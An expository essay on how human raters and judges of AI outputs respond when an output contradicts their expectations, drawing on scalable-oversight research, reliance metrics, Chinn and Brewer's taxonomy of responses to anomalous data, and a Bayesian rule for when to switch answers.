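# How human evaluators respond to model outputs that contradict their expectations

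## Evaluators, expectations and contradicting outputs

Developers of AI models rely on evaluators, people who judge whether a model's outputs are correct, good or safe. Researchers call them "judges" in work on AI debate and "raters" in work on data annotation. Before reading an output, evaluators usually have some idea of the right answer and of what the model is good at. Sometimes the output conflicts with one of those ideas.

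Suppose a rater is marking a model's answer to the question of which planet is nearest to Earth on average over time. She is sure it is Venus. The model's answer is Mercury, on the grounds that Venus comes closer to Earth than any other planet but also spends long stretches on the far side of the Sun, while Mercury's small orbit never takes it as far away. The argument sounds plausible, but the rater has only a minute or two and no astronomer to ask. She can mark the answer wrong, look for a flaw in the argument, decide that the question must have meant something else, accept the answer on trust, or work through the geometry and change her mind.

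Research on science students distinguishes seven responses to contradictory data. Most of them leave the old belief intact, and these can together be called "discounting". Discounting is not necessarily a mistake. Whether the rater should give up her belief about Venus depends on how reliable she and the model each are on such questions.

Several kinds of people evaluate model outputs. Crowd raters are paid to work through large numbers of outputs, often without special knowledge of the subject. Domain experts such as physicians, lawyers or mathematicians check the outputs that crowd raters cannot. Benchmark authors write test questions and an answer key, the reference answers used to score outputs, so they indirectly judge every model later tested on the benchmark. Safety reviewers look for signs of danger in outputs and test records.

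Evaluators' judgements are used in different ways, so their mistakes do different kinds of damage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model towards outputs that people rated highly, so a rater who marks a correct answer wrong pushes the model slightly towards the incorrect answer the rater expected. A mistake in an answer key lowers the score of every model that answers the question correctly. A safety reviewer's misjudgement can delay the release of a harmless model or contribute to the release of a dangerous one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, argue that if developers keep using human feedback, it will have to be accurate on important tasks even when AI systems reach and then exceed expert level. As models approach that level, a growing share of the outputs that contradict an evaluator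 will be correct.

### Beliefs about the answer and beliefs about the model

The rater's certainty about Venus is a belief about the answer. She probably also has a belief about the model, such as that it is strong on general knowledge or hopeless at geometry. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) think evaluators are unlikely to approach a question with no prior view of the possible answers. They add that even highly trained judges may assume the model is very competent because someone is paying them to evaluate it.

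An output can confirm one of these beliefs and contradict the other. Suppose the rater is an astronomer who knows that the answer is Mercury but expects the model to repeat the popular mistake, Venus. If the model answers Mercury and gets the averaging right, the output confirms her belief about the answer and contradicts her belief about the model. An answer of Venus would do the reverse. If she had started with a high opinion of the model, Venus would have contradicted both beliefs.

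The rater's beliefs about the answer and about the model also affect each other. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes two formal models of testimony. In both, how much a claim should change a listener's mind depends on how reliable she thinks the source is, and the claim is itself evidence about that reliability. Someone who announces that the Earth is flat, for example, loses credibility. The rater who reads "Mercury" can therefore raise her probability for Mercury, lower her opinion of the model, or do some of each.

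The two formal models differ in how they define an unreliable source. In the model by Bovens and Hartmann, its reports have no connection with the truth, as if it were tossing a coin, so a listener who is sure of its unreliability should ignore it. Olsson and Angere's model also allows for a source that tends to be wrong, whose claims count as evidence for the opposite. Collins and colleagues call this property anti-reliability and give the example of a used-car dealer who recommends one vehicle over another.

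A rater may mark an output wrong because she is confident in her own answer or because she has no confidence in the model, and her marks will look the same in either case. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to ask raters about both beliefs, or vary one and hold the other fixed.

### Right and wrong on each side

So far, this section has set aside who is right, though Mercury is the correct answer. Considering who is right gives four cases, and a different error is possible in each.

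| Evaluator's first answer | Model's output | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The evaluator drops a right answer that the model shares |
| Right | Wrong | Harmful switch: the evaluator gives up a right answer for the model's wrong one |
| Wrong | Right | Missed beneficial switch: the evaluator keeps a wrong answer that the output could have corrected |
| Wrong | Wrong | Shared error: the evaluator approves a wrong output because it matches her own view |

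A switch is beneficial if someone changes a wrong answer to a right one after seeing the output, and harmful if they change a right answer to a wrong one. The rater who is sure of Venus is in the third row, but to her the situation feels exactly like the one in the second.

Other papers use different terms for the same events. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses "over-reliance" for switching from a correct answer to a wrong output, "correct AI reliance" for switching from a wrong answer to a correct output, "incorrect self-reliance" for keeping a wrong answer when the output is correct, and "correct self-reliance" for keeping a correct answer when the output is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, compare three such schemes and find that they differ most over cases where the person and the model agree. When both make the same error and the person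 does not correct it, one scheme counts this as over-reliance. Another excludes such cases because agreement does not show whether the person relied on the model.

The first row seems odd, but an evaluator who regards the model as anti-reliable might abandon an answer on finding that the model agrees with it. The fourth row is a more ordinary danger. When the output matches the evaluator's view, nothing prompts a second look, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that agreement with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning. If a question has more than two possible answers, the evaluator and the model can also disagree when both are wrong, for example if the evaluator says Venus and the model says Mars, and switching then replaces one wrong answer with another.

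The four cases are kept separate because a single accuracy figure mixes them together. In an invented set of 100 two-answer questions, the evaluator and the model are both right on 50 and both wrong on 10. Only the evaluator is right on 20, and only the model is right on the other 20. Each alone scores 70 per cent.

Two evaluators who start from these same first answers can reach the same score in different ways. One never changes her mind, so she misses all 20 of the model's corrections and finishes with 50 + 20 = 70 right. The other always adopts the model's answer. She gains the 20 corrections but loses 20 answers she had right, so she also finishes with 50 + 20 = 70. Someone who could tell in each disagreement whether the model's output was right would have scored 90.

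The same cancelling can hide the effect of a change in procedure. If evaluators in this set begin by making 15 harmful and 15 beneficial switches, and a warning about the model's mistakes cuts both numbers to 5, accuracy stays at 70 per cent. Yet the warning has prevented ten switches to wrong answers and ten to right ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the judgements are for. A safety reviewer may well accept it, but a benchmark author looking for mistakes in her own answer key should not.

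Some common measures share this weakness. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes studies that only compare the accuracy of a person working with AI to that of the person alone. In the invented example, this comparison would show no difference. Other studies report the switch fraction, which is how often people switch from their first answer to the AI's, or the weight of advice, which is how far they shift towards the advice on a continuous scale. Raees and Papangelis object that switch and agreement rates do not account for whether the advice was correct.

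A better summary uses only the disagreements and reports two figures. "Relative self-reliance" is the share of cases in which the evaluator kept her answer, among those where she was right at first. "Relative AI reliance" is the share in which she switched to the model's answer, among those where the model was right. An evaluator who never switches scores 100 per cent on the first and 0 per cent on the second, and one who always switches scores the reverse. To calculate either figure, a researcher needs the evaluator's first answer, recorded before the output appears. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected answers in that order.

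### Four biases that are easy to confuse

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. The rater shows it if she looks hard for flaws in the argument for Mercury but never asks what evidence she has for Venus.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an answer because it came from a machine, while paying too little attention to evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on automated advice in hiring, quotes a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two errors. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation. The rater would commit one if she knew the right planet but accepted the model's wrong answer. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't detect it. For example, a safety reviewer might skim past a dangerous transcript that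 an automatic filter didn't flag.

*Belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument's reasoning by whether its conclusion is believable. The rater would call the argument about orbits weak because it concludes that the answer is Mercury, but would have accepted a worse argument for Venus. This matters most where evaluators grade reasoning as well as answers. They may give full marks to a proof with a broken step because it reaches the expected result, or fail a valid proof because its result is surprising.

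In *anchoring*, whatever information comes first pulls later estimates towards it. If the rater writes down "95 per cent Venus" before she sees the output, she may stay close to that number; if she sees the output first, the model's answer may become the anchor. Researchers need a recorded first answer to separate the four cases, but recording it may make people more stubborn than they would be in ordinary work.

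In the Venus case, confirmation bias pushes the evaluator towards keeping Venus, and automation bias pushes her towards accepting Mercury. An evaluator who ends up agreeing with the model may still have shown confirmation bias, because the bias favours whatever a person believes at the time, and she may have got that belief from the model a minute earlier.

A rater with no view on whether two drugs are safe to take together might provisionally accept a model's answer that they are, because she trusts the source. She then conscientiously searches for pages on the safe use of the combination, but she is now defending the answer as if it were her own. She finds two pages that sound reassuring, reads a third that mentions a risk as being about higher doses, and approves the output with more confidence than she had before. In their review *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*,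 Romeo and Conti (2025) describe how an AI recommendation can prime people to look for evidence that supports it. Recchia and colleagues raise the same worry about the supervision of AI systems, where evaluators will often see the model's answer before or during their own assessment. They describe the ideal judge as someone who has neutral priors and does not know which side the model favours.

If evaluators approve wrong outputs because they never check them, more time and better tools for checking should help. But if they check in a one-sided way, the same time and tools may only make them more confident.

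### Consultancy, debate and calibration

Much of the experimental work on evaluators comes from research on scalable oversight, which studies how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. This research often uses one of two set-ups. In *consultancy*, one AI argues for one answer and a person judges, usually after questioning it. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces debate to a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, and consultancy to Michael and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 as a baseline for debate. The hope behind debate is that each side will point out flaws in the other's case that the judge could recognise but not find unaided.

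Consultancy comes in two forms, and results from one do not apply to the other. In the older form, which *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) calls "random consultancy", the experimenter assigns the AI to argue for the correct answer half the time and the incorrect one otherwise. In *open consultancy*, the AI argues for the answer it chooses.

A judge who believes everything is right half the time in random consultancy, however good the model is. In open consultancy she is right as often as the model, so if the model answers 75 per cent of the questions correctly, she scores 75 per cent without evaluating anything. Blind deference can therefore look like competence in open consultancy, while random consultancy exposes it. Open consultancy is closer to the situation of the rater with the Venus question, who sees the model's actual answer and has a view of how good the model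 generally is.

Many of these experiments also ask evaluators how confident they are. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. When a well-calibrated evaluator gives answers an 80 per cent chance of being right, about 80 per cent of them are. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared error in stated probabilities, where lower is better. In its simplest form, giving 0.9 to an answer adds an error of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if the answer is right and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 if it is wrong. An evaluator who always gives 0.5 scores 0.25.

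An evaluator can be well calibrated without being able to tell right outputs from wrong ones. In the invented set of 100 questions, the evaluator who adopts every model answer and always states 70 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated. But confidence ratings pick up changes that a count of switches misses. If the rater reads the argument about Mercury and goes from 95 per cent sure of Venus to 60 per cent, she has not switched, and her mark for the output may be the same as before, but the output has made her much less sure of her answer.

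## How science students respond to contradictory data

Science teachers, like developers who rely on evaluators, often present people with information that contradicts what they already believe. Many young children think that the Earth is flat, and many young adults finish university physics courses still holding pre-Newtonian ideas about motion. A common remedy is to show students evidence that their beliefs cannot explain, which researchers call "anomalous data".

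Showing students data that contradict their beliefs often fails to change those beliefs. In one study, students who believed that heavy objects fall faster than light ones watched a teacher drop two blocks of different weights from the same height. The blocks seemed to land together. Two middle-school students decided that the blocks had fallen at different rates, but that the difference over a metre was too small to see. Others decided that the blocks must have weighed the same.

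In *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, Chinn and Brewer (1993) collected cases from classrooms, psychology experiments and the history of science in which people met data that contradicted their theories, and sorted the responses into seven types. Those theories were about the physical world, but an evaluator with a theory about a model can respond in the same ways. In an invented example, a mathematician who believes that models can only recombine proofs from their training data is grading a model's proofs. One of them is of a lemma that she has been trying to prove for months and that, as far as she knows, nobody has published a proof of.

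### Seven responses

An evaluator could *ignore* the problem a proof poses for her belief. She skims the proof, sees familiar notation and grades it with the day's routine ones, without noticing anything to explain. Chinn and Brewer give the example of Maria, a middle-school student reading a text that used milk to show how all food can be traced back to green plants. Maria said the text was just about how we get milk from cows, and that she already knew most of it.

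People who *reject* data give a reason, though it can be vague. Most students in one physics class believed that electric current wears out as it goes round a circuit, so less leaves a light bulb than enters it. Their teacher put a meter on each side of the bulb, and the readings matched. Many students blamed the meters, the bulb or the battery. Other people reject data as the result of chance or even fraud. When a teacher heated one of two balls of steel wool on a balance and the heated ball became heavier, several students claimed the balance was rigged. The mathematician would be rejecting the proof if she said it must have a gap somewhere, or that someone had slipped the answer into the prompt.

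Another option is to *exclude* the data from the theory's scope. By the age of six or seven, the children in one study believed that blocks balance at their middle. When the researchers gave them blocks with lead hidden in one end, the children declared these blocks impossible to balance and didn't worry about them further. Similarly, the mathematician might decide that the lemma is bookkeeping and that her view was only ever about real mathematics. She then doesn't need to settle whether the proof is correct.

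Someone who holds data *in abeyance* accepts them, admits that their theory can't explain them yet, and trusts that one day it will. An undergraduate who had taken five physics courses read about quantum experiments that contradicted his belief that things have definite properties whether or not anyone observes them. He kept the belief and wrote, "Not sure--I'll tell you in 20 years." The mathematician might accept the proof and assume that somebody will eventually find the original in an old journal.

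An evaluator who already has an explanation that fits her theory is *reinterpreting* the data. She might say that a model's proof is a well-known argument with the variables renamed. Piaget described a six-year-old who expected a balance to behave like a seesaw, with one pan up and the other down. When the experimenter put a weight in each pan, the pans stayed level. The child looked closely at the balance, then said the pans were level because both weights were light.

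Sometimes people accept the data and make *peripheral changes* to their theory. Some children who hear from adults that the Earth is round conclude that it is a flat disc. Others decide that there are two Earths, a flat one that people live on and a round one up in space. The mathematician could concede that models do original work in combinatorics, where searching through many cases helps, but insist that they do it nowhere else.

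Finally, she could *change her theory* and conclude that models can find new proofs. This happens in classrooms. In one small study, 12 people believed that an object's weight determines how much water it displaces. Three of them switched to the correct theory, that volume determines it, after seeing evidence for it.

Chinn and Brewer call the other six responses "theory-preserving". One of these, peripheral change, is a borderline case of discounting because the person does give something up, but it can protect a belief very effectively. In one study, the share of students who agreed that fossils were put on Earth to confuse humans rose from 1 per cent before a three-week unit on evolution to 7 per cent afterwards. Chinn and Brewer interpret this to mean that some creationist students had added a new belief about fossils to keep their old belief about creation.

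### The three questions behind the classification

The seven responses can also be derived from whether the person accepts the data as valid, whether she explains them or explains why they are wrong, and whether she changes her theory. Chinn and Brewer answer these three questions for each response as follows.

| Response | Accepts the data? | Explains them? | Changes the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
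| Ignoring | No | No | No |
| Rejecting | No | Yes | No |
| Excluding | Yes, or undecided | No | No |
| Holding in abeyance | Yes | Not yet | No |
| Reinterpreting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Peripheral change | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Theory change | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Chinn and Brewer think the remaining combinations are psychologically implausible. In their view, for example, nobody would change a theory without explaining the data, since explaining the data is the only reason to change it.

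That seems doubtful for evaluators, though it may be true of a physics class. A rater who accepts a model's answer on trust has changed her belief without explaining anything. The table has no row for this kind of deference, although Chinn and Brewer describe students who adopted a simple account of heat and temperature that they couldn't apply, apparently to save effort. So the classification is best read as a list of the ways people resist a contradicting output, plus one of the ways they give in to it.

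Most of these differences don't show up in a mark. The mathematician could mark the proof correct and then exclude it, hold it in abeyance, reinterpret it, make a peripheral change to her theory, or give the theory up. What she expects of the next proof depends on which of these she does. Chinn and Brewer could tell the responses apart because students had explained themselves, aloud or in writing.

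### What decides which response people choose

Chinn and Brewer list ten factors that influence how people respond to contradictory data. These concern the person's existing knowledge, the alternative theory, the data, and how carefully the person thinks about the data.

The best-supported factor is *entrenchment*. A belief is entrenched if a lot of evidence supports it and the person uses it to explain many other things, or if it serves a personal or social goal. In a study by Sherman and Kunda, people read that heavy caffeine consumers were at risk of a serious disease. Heavy consumers were less persuaded than light consumers and rated the research methods as less sound. An evaluator who has said publicly that models can't do mathematics has a similar interest in finding a gap in a model's proof.

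Students can use background knowledge to find objections to data that contradict their views. Lord, Ross and Lepper gave students who supported or opposed capital punishment a report of a study that contradicted their view of whether it deters crime. At first the students became less sure of their position. After reading a critique of the study's methods, they became more convinced of it than they had been at the start. Chinn and Brewer suspect that the students would have rejected the study immediately if they had been able to think of the criticisms themselves. They conclude that a lack of background knowledge can make it easier to change someone's mind.

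On this view, an expert evaluator should be harder to persuade than a crowd rater, because an expert can always think of another objection. But in a study of electrical circuits, people with better-developed ideas of how circuits work were more likely to change their beliefs in response to anomalous data. The others apparently didn't understand the subject well enough to see what the data meant.

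Students' responses also depend on how credible and how ambiguous the data are. People reject data that aren't credible, and data can be made more credible by coming from an expert or unbiased source. For an evaluator, the source is the model, so her opinion of the model affects how credible she finds its output. Ambiguous data are easy to reinterpret. Students who watched an experimenter heat acetone, which turns into an invisible gas, resisted the conclusion that its weight stays the same, while those who watched iodine turn into a visible coloured gas were much more likely to agree. By the same logic, an evaluator should find it harder to explain away a program that runs and passes its tests than a page of plausible argument.

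Several lines of evidence can rule out students' objections one at a time. A class of fourth-graders believed that sweaters produce heat, and they put thermometers inside some sweaters to prove it. When the temperature didn't rise, they said they hadn't waited long enough and left the thermometers in overnight. Next they blamed cold draughts and sealed the sweaters in plastic bags. After several days, when they were running out of explanations, their teacher suggested that the heat might come from the body, and at least some of them changed their minds.

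People are also more likely to change their minds if they think hard about the evidence, which they do when the issue affects them personally or when they expect to justify their views to others. In one experiment, students who believed that people need eight hours' sleep read arguments for sleeping much less. Those who expected to discuss the subject with their peers processed the arguments more deeply and were more convinced by them, though that doesn't mean the arguments were right.

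### How often people discount correct data

Most of this evidence consists of single cases, which show that a response occurs but not how common it is. Chinn and Brewer report a study by Pickering and Monts of chemistry undergraduates whose own laboratory results contradicted their prior beliefs. Although the results were correct, 45 per cent of the students called them wrong. Of those, 53 per cent named a specific fault in the method, and the other 47 per cent gave a vague explanation or merely asserted that there had been a mistake. So about one student in five (0.45 × 0.47 ≈ 0.21) dismissed a correct result without a specific reason. Students do make mistakes in teaching laboratories, so it isn't unreasonable for them to suspect one.

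Gorman asked participants to discover a rule by testing their guesses, and told them that results contradicting their hypothesis had a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. Participants often rejected those results, apparently assuming that any contradicting result was among the faulty 20 per cent. But at those odds a contradicting result is correct four times out of five, and if errors are independent, the chance that two such results are both wrong is only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). Gorman also found that the possibility of error made it harder for groups to abandon a rule even after they had clearly disproved it.

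Evaluators are in much the same position as Gorman's participants. All evaluators know that models make mistakes, so they can always explain an unexpected output as a model error, and that explanation takes no effort to think of.

In Chinn and Brewer (1992), *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data*, 54 undergraduates read about the theory that a meteor impact caused the extinction of the dinosaurs. Half of them read a five-page text with many pieces of evidence for the theory, and the other half read about only one piece, the unusual amount of the metal iridium in a layer of clay from that time. Everyone then read evidence against the theory and about the rival theory that volcanoes were the cause. The students who had read the longer text were less likely to abandon the impact theory.

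The experiment shows the effect of entrenchment, as intended, but it doesn't show that the students were stubborn. Students in the long-text group had read 11 pieces of evidence, of which the impact theory could explain nine and the volcano theory three. Those in the other group had read three pieces, of which the impact theory explained one, while the volcano theory was consistent with all three. Both groups preferred the theory that accounted for more of what they had read, which seems reasonable.

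*Factors that Influence How People Respond to Anomalous Data* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) describes a second experiment, in which 64 undergraduates read about the impact theory and seven pieces of evidence for it. Half of them also read about the volcano theory. All of them then read either weak or strong evidence against the impact theory. In one weak version, two scientists had examined the clay at a single site and concluded that it had built up over 10,000 years, which is too slow for an impact. In the strong version, many scientists around the world had reached that conclusion by two independent methods. Chinn and Brewer designed the strong evidence to answer every objection that students in a pilot study had raised against the weak evidence.

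Neither difference had a measurable effect. On a scale from 0 to 10, belief in the impact theory fell by 0.97 among students who knew of the alternative and by 0.72 among those who didn't, a gap well within chance. Students found the strong and weak evidence about equally believable, with average ratings of 5.4 and 5.6. Of the 16 students who rejected the strong evidence, seven attacked one of its two lines and ignored the other.

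According to the framework, people should be more willing to give up a theory when they have an alternative and when the evidence against it is stronger. Chinn and Brewer suggest that students don't much need a theory of dinosaur extinction, and so may not mind being left without one. That is possible, but the experiment, with 64 people in four groups, may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. Either way, the list of seven responses has better support than the list of factors that are supposed to determine which one a person gives.

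Chinn and Brewer (1998) tested this list of responses in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*. The results generally supported the list but indicated an eighth response, being unsure whether the data are valid. This addition is important for evaluators because a rater with two minutes and no way to check an answer may not know whether to believe it, and a form that offers only "correct" and "incorrect" won't record that uncertainty.

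Chinn and Brewer think that scientists respond to anomalies in the same basic ways as students, and they give historical examples of each. One of Galileo's opponents looked through the telescope and conceded that he saw mountains on the Moon, but proposed that a transparent crystal sphere surrounded them, so that the Moon was still perfectly round. Historical studies disagree about how typical such behaviour is. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn, who reviewed these studies, contrast Chinn and Brewer's range of responses with Kulkarni and Simon's finding that some famous scientists made important discoveries by deliberately following up surprising results. Kevin Dunbar, who observed scientists at work, found that individual scientists were quick to discard a hypothesis. Scientists who find an anomaly in their own data can run the experiment again the next day, an option that raters with a queue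 of outputs usually don't have.

### Does confronting students with a contradiction help?

Since the 1980s, many science educators have tried to change students' minds by finding out what they believe and then presenting information that contradicts it. The results have been mixed, partly because students often don't experience the information as contradictory. Margarita Limón made this point in a 2001 critical review, arguing that a contradiction has to be meaningful to the student, which depends on prior knowledge and motivation, among other things. Patrice Potvin's later review concludes that contradiction is rather inefficient without supporting activities or an available alternative.

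Some students who thought that electric current wears out kept that belief despite large amounts of contrary evidence, because the evidence didn't answer their sensible question of why batteries go flat if the current is the same all the way round the circuit. They changed their minds only after the teacher used an analogy to explain how a battery can lose energy while the current stays constant.

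*Knowledge Building as a Mediator of Conflict in Conceptual Change* (Chan, Burtis and Bereiter, 1997) reports a study of 108 students from a high school in suburban Toronto. Half were in grade 9 and half in grades 12 to 13, and most had never had a formal lesson on evolution. The researchers excluded creationists and randomly assigned the rest to one of four conditions. Students worked either alone or with a partner, and they read statements about evolution in an order that either maximised or minimised conflict with their beliefs. The researchers called the low-conflict order "assimilation".

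Each student or pair first rated the importance of four ideas, including that animals' needs direct evolution and that evolution depends on chance changes. A computer program used the ratings to estimate how strongly each of eight scientifically valid statements would contradict the students' beliefs. The experimenter started with the most contradictory statement in the conflict conditions and with the best-fitting one in the assimilation conditions. Students could revise their ratings after each statement, and the program then selected the next one. Everyone read all eight statements, so the conflict and assimilation conditions differed only in the order of the statements.

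Students thought aloud or talked to a partner as they read statements about evolution, and the researchers scored what they said on five levels. One statement explained that deer can't choose to evolve long legs, but that deer born with longer legs run faster, survive more often and leave more offspring. At the lowest level, a student talked about giraffes and the drawbacks of being tall. At the second, a student agreed that animals can't choose to adapt, but added that the environment has to adapt to them. At the third, students understood a statement but didn't consider what it meant for their own beliefs. One accepted that natural selection explained a change in the colour of moths, then called this the only case where it had happened. At the top two levels, which the researchers called "knowledge building", students treated the new information as a problem. One wondered how the deer had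 got long legs, and worked out that the change might come in a deer's offspring and not in its own lifetime.

Relatively few students rejected the contradictory statements outright. Most said they accepted the statements and then blended them with what they already believed. This is a concern for anyone who collects ratings, because an evaluator can also agree with an output she has misread as confirming her view.

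The researchers compared how students in each condition thought while reading, what they knew afterwards, and how far their ratings had moved towards experts' ratings.

| Outcome | Conflict compared with assimilation | Partner compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Level of thinking | Higher | No difference on average, but fewer low-level and more middle-level responses |
| Knowledge afterwards | Higher, but only among the older students | No overall difference; the older students wrote better summaries |
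| Ratings of eight specific statements, made individually | More improvement | No difference |
| Ratings of the four main ideas, made jointly by pairs | More improvement | No overall difference; pairs did better than individuals under conflict |

Conflict with a partner had the highest ratings of the main ideas among the four conditions. Conflict alone also produced more thinking and more belief change than assimilation did. In the assimilation conditions, having a partner made students less likely to give the shallowest responses, but Chan and colleagues found no sign that they learned more. The younger students got no measurable benefit from conflict on the knowledge test.

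The order of the statements strongly affected how students read them. In the conflict conditions, half of the responses to the first statement counted as knowledge building, while in the assimilation conditions 79 per cent were low-level. For the statement that clashed most with students' beliefs, 39 per cent of responses were knowledge building when it was among the first three, and 9 per cent when it was among the last three. This suggests that an evaluator might respond differently to the strongest objection to her view if she meets it at the beginning rather than after several outputs that seem to support her.

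But conflict didn't seem to do much by itself. Grade, prior knowledge and conflict together accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in what students knew afterwards. When the researchers added students' level of thinking, the figure rose to 48 per cent, and conflict no longer had a significant direct effect. Chan and colleagues conclude that conflict helps only if it gets students to treat the new information as something that needs explaining.

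This conclusion is plausible but weaker than the result about conflict itself, because the researchers assigned conflict at random but couldn't control how hard students thought about the statements. Students who thought harder may also have been more intelligent or more motivated, and might have learned more in any condition. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such differences could complicate the interpretation.

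If they are right, what might be called *conflict-based designs* may not change an evaluator's view. These evaluation procedures, such as AI debate, deliberately confront the evaluator with the case against a belief or an output. She can read that case, restate her view and move on, as many of these students did.

### Talking it over with a classmate

Discussion with classmates, who may notice what a student has missed, has had mixed results. In *Collaborative Processing of Incompatible Information* (1995), a report on the same 108 students, Carol Chan reviews earlier findings that confronting different ideas in class worked for older students but not for younger ones, that students often failed to detect a conflict, and that social norms tended to outweigh the evidence.

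Two features of the Toronto study made it hard for partners to help each other. The students got no detailed instruction in how to work together, and the researchers didn't pair students who disagreed, because most had similar intuitions about evolution. Partners who share a mistake can discuss it at length without noticing it. Panels of evaluators may have the same problem if all their members come from the same background.

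In Chan's transcripts, one pair of students missed an opportunity to learn because neither noticed that they were using "chance" in different senses. One student suggested that deer might be born with long legs by chance. His partner agreed that chance was involved, since long-legged deer have a better chance of survival. They were soon asking whether they had got any answers right. In another pair, a student said that pollution had made some moths turn black. Her partner pointed out that, according to the text, the change did not depend on the environment. The first student went back to the text and admitted that she found it hard to agree with.

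To see whether this difference was typical, Chan compared four students who had learned a lot with four who had learned little. The successful students were more likely to treat what their partner said as a problem to explain. The comparison can't show that this way of talking caused the learning, because it included only eight students and Chan selected them by how much they had learned. But it fits the other findings, which suggest that a partner adds little if the two students simply agree.

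### What does not carry over to evaluators

In Pickering and Monts' laboratory and in the Toronto study, the researchers knew the data were correct, so they could treat each refusal to accept the data as a failure and each change of mind as progress. In terms of the four cases, these studies cover people who start out wrong and receive a right answer. They can measure beneficial switches and missed opportunities to make them, but not harmful switches.

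If a contradicting output is wrong, the same seven responses can protect a correct belief. Chinn and Brewer want students to change theories reflectively rather than blindly. They argue that a physics student shouldn't give up the laws of thermodynamics just because a newspaper reports that someone has invented a perpetual motion machine. In their dinosaur experiments, some students defended the impact theory against the evidence, and most geologists accept that theory today. One student reasonably rejected a laboratory simulation because a small rock is a poor model of the Earth.

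The Piltdown hoax is an example of a harmful switch between theories. After the skull's supposed discovery in an English gravel pit in 1912, several scientists argued that it was a human skull mixed up with an ape's jaw. This was a reinterpretation in Chinn and Brewer's sense, and it was correct. The hoaxer responded by planting pieces of a second fake skull at another site. The scientists gave up their objection because they reasoned that nobody would find the same chance mixture twice. Judged by their response alone, they did what a good science student should do, which is to change a theory to fit new evidence.

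A teaching method that works in a classroom could harm evaluation. Before students in Chan and colleagues' study read each statement, the experimenter told them that scientists generally accepted it. A student could have improved her ratings simply by trusting the statements, though she would probably have struggled to use them to explain how ducks evolved webbed feet. A procedure that makes evaluators more willing to believe what they read would add harmful switches as well as beneficial ones.

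Evaluators also can't always overcome a doubt by repeating a test, as the teacher did with the sweaters. The thermometers gave the right reading every time, so each new test ruled out another bad explanation. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time someone asks, and can support it with a new argument each time.

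## When discounting a surprising output is correct

An evaluator who can't repeat a test or look up the answer has to decide how much an output that contradicts her belief should change it. Probability theory provides a benchmark by describing what a perfectly consistent evaluator would conclude, whether or not real evaluators come close.

### The switching rule

Take a question with two possible answers, A and B. The evaluator gives A a probability of q. The model answers questions like this correctly with probability r, and it says B. Either B is right and so is the model, which has probability (1 − q)r, or A is right and the model has made a mistake, which has probability q(1 − r). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, then gives

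P(B) = (1 − q)r / [(1 − q)r + q(1 − r)]

The evaluator should switch to the model's answer only if the model's reliability on such questions (r) is greater than her confidence in her own answer (q), because only then is the model's answer more likely than not to be correct.

| Confidence in A (q) | Model's reliability (r) | Probability that B is right | Switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.25 | No |
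| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.68 | Yes |

Suppose an evaluator answers 400 questions, all with 90 per cent confidence, and the model is right 75 per cent of the time. If her confidence is accurate, she gets 360 right, and the model contradicts her on 90 of those. She gets 40 wrong, and the model is right on 30 of them. The model therefore contradicts her 120 times. She scores 360 if she never switches to the model's answer and 300 if she always does. Unless she can tell the 30 cases where the model is right from the 90 where it is wrong, she does best by never switching. A researcher who tested her only on those 30 would see her reject every correct output and might well conclude that she was stubborn.

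In the table's top row, the evaluator should stay with A but lower their confidence from 90 to 75 per cent. Ignoring the data, one of the seven responses seen in science students, is therefore hard to defend even when the evaluator is right to keep the old answer.

The rule also weights both kinds of mistake equally. If a safety reviewer thinks a harmful switch is four times as bad as a missed beneficial one, she should switch only when P(B) is above 80 per cent, so she would keep A in all three rows. A one-in-four chance that an answer key is wrong gives a benchmark author good reason to check the key, but not enough reason to change it.

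### When the model's reliability is unknown

Evaluators rarely know r, the model's reliability. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be reliable, meaning right 95 per cent of the time, or to be guessing, like Bovens and Hartmann's coin-tossing source. She is 90 per cent sure of A, and the model outputs B. A reliable model would contradict her 14 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05), and a guessing one 50 per cent of the time. The probability that the model is reliable therefore falls from 50 to 22 per cent (0.14 / 0.64). If it contradicts her on another question where she is just as sure, the probability falls to about 7 per cent.

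The first contradiction should also raise her probability for B from 10 to 23 per cent. That figure already allows for the chance that the model is guessing. If she then decided that the model was probably guessing and discounted its answer again, she would be counting the same evidence twice and would lower her probability for B to about 14 per cent.

These numbers hold only if the evaluator is well calibrated. If she is right on only 60 per cent of the questions where she claims to be 90 per cent sure, a reliable model will contradict her on 41 per cent of them, because she is often wrong. A contradiction is then weak evidence against the model, and the first one should have lowered the probability that the model is reliable to 45 per cent instead of 22.

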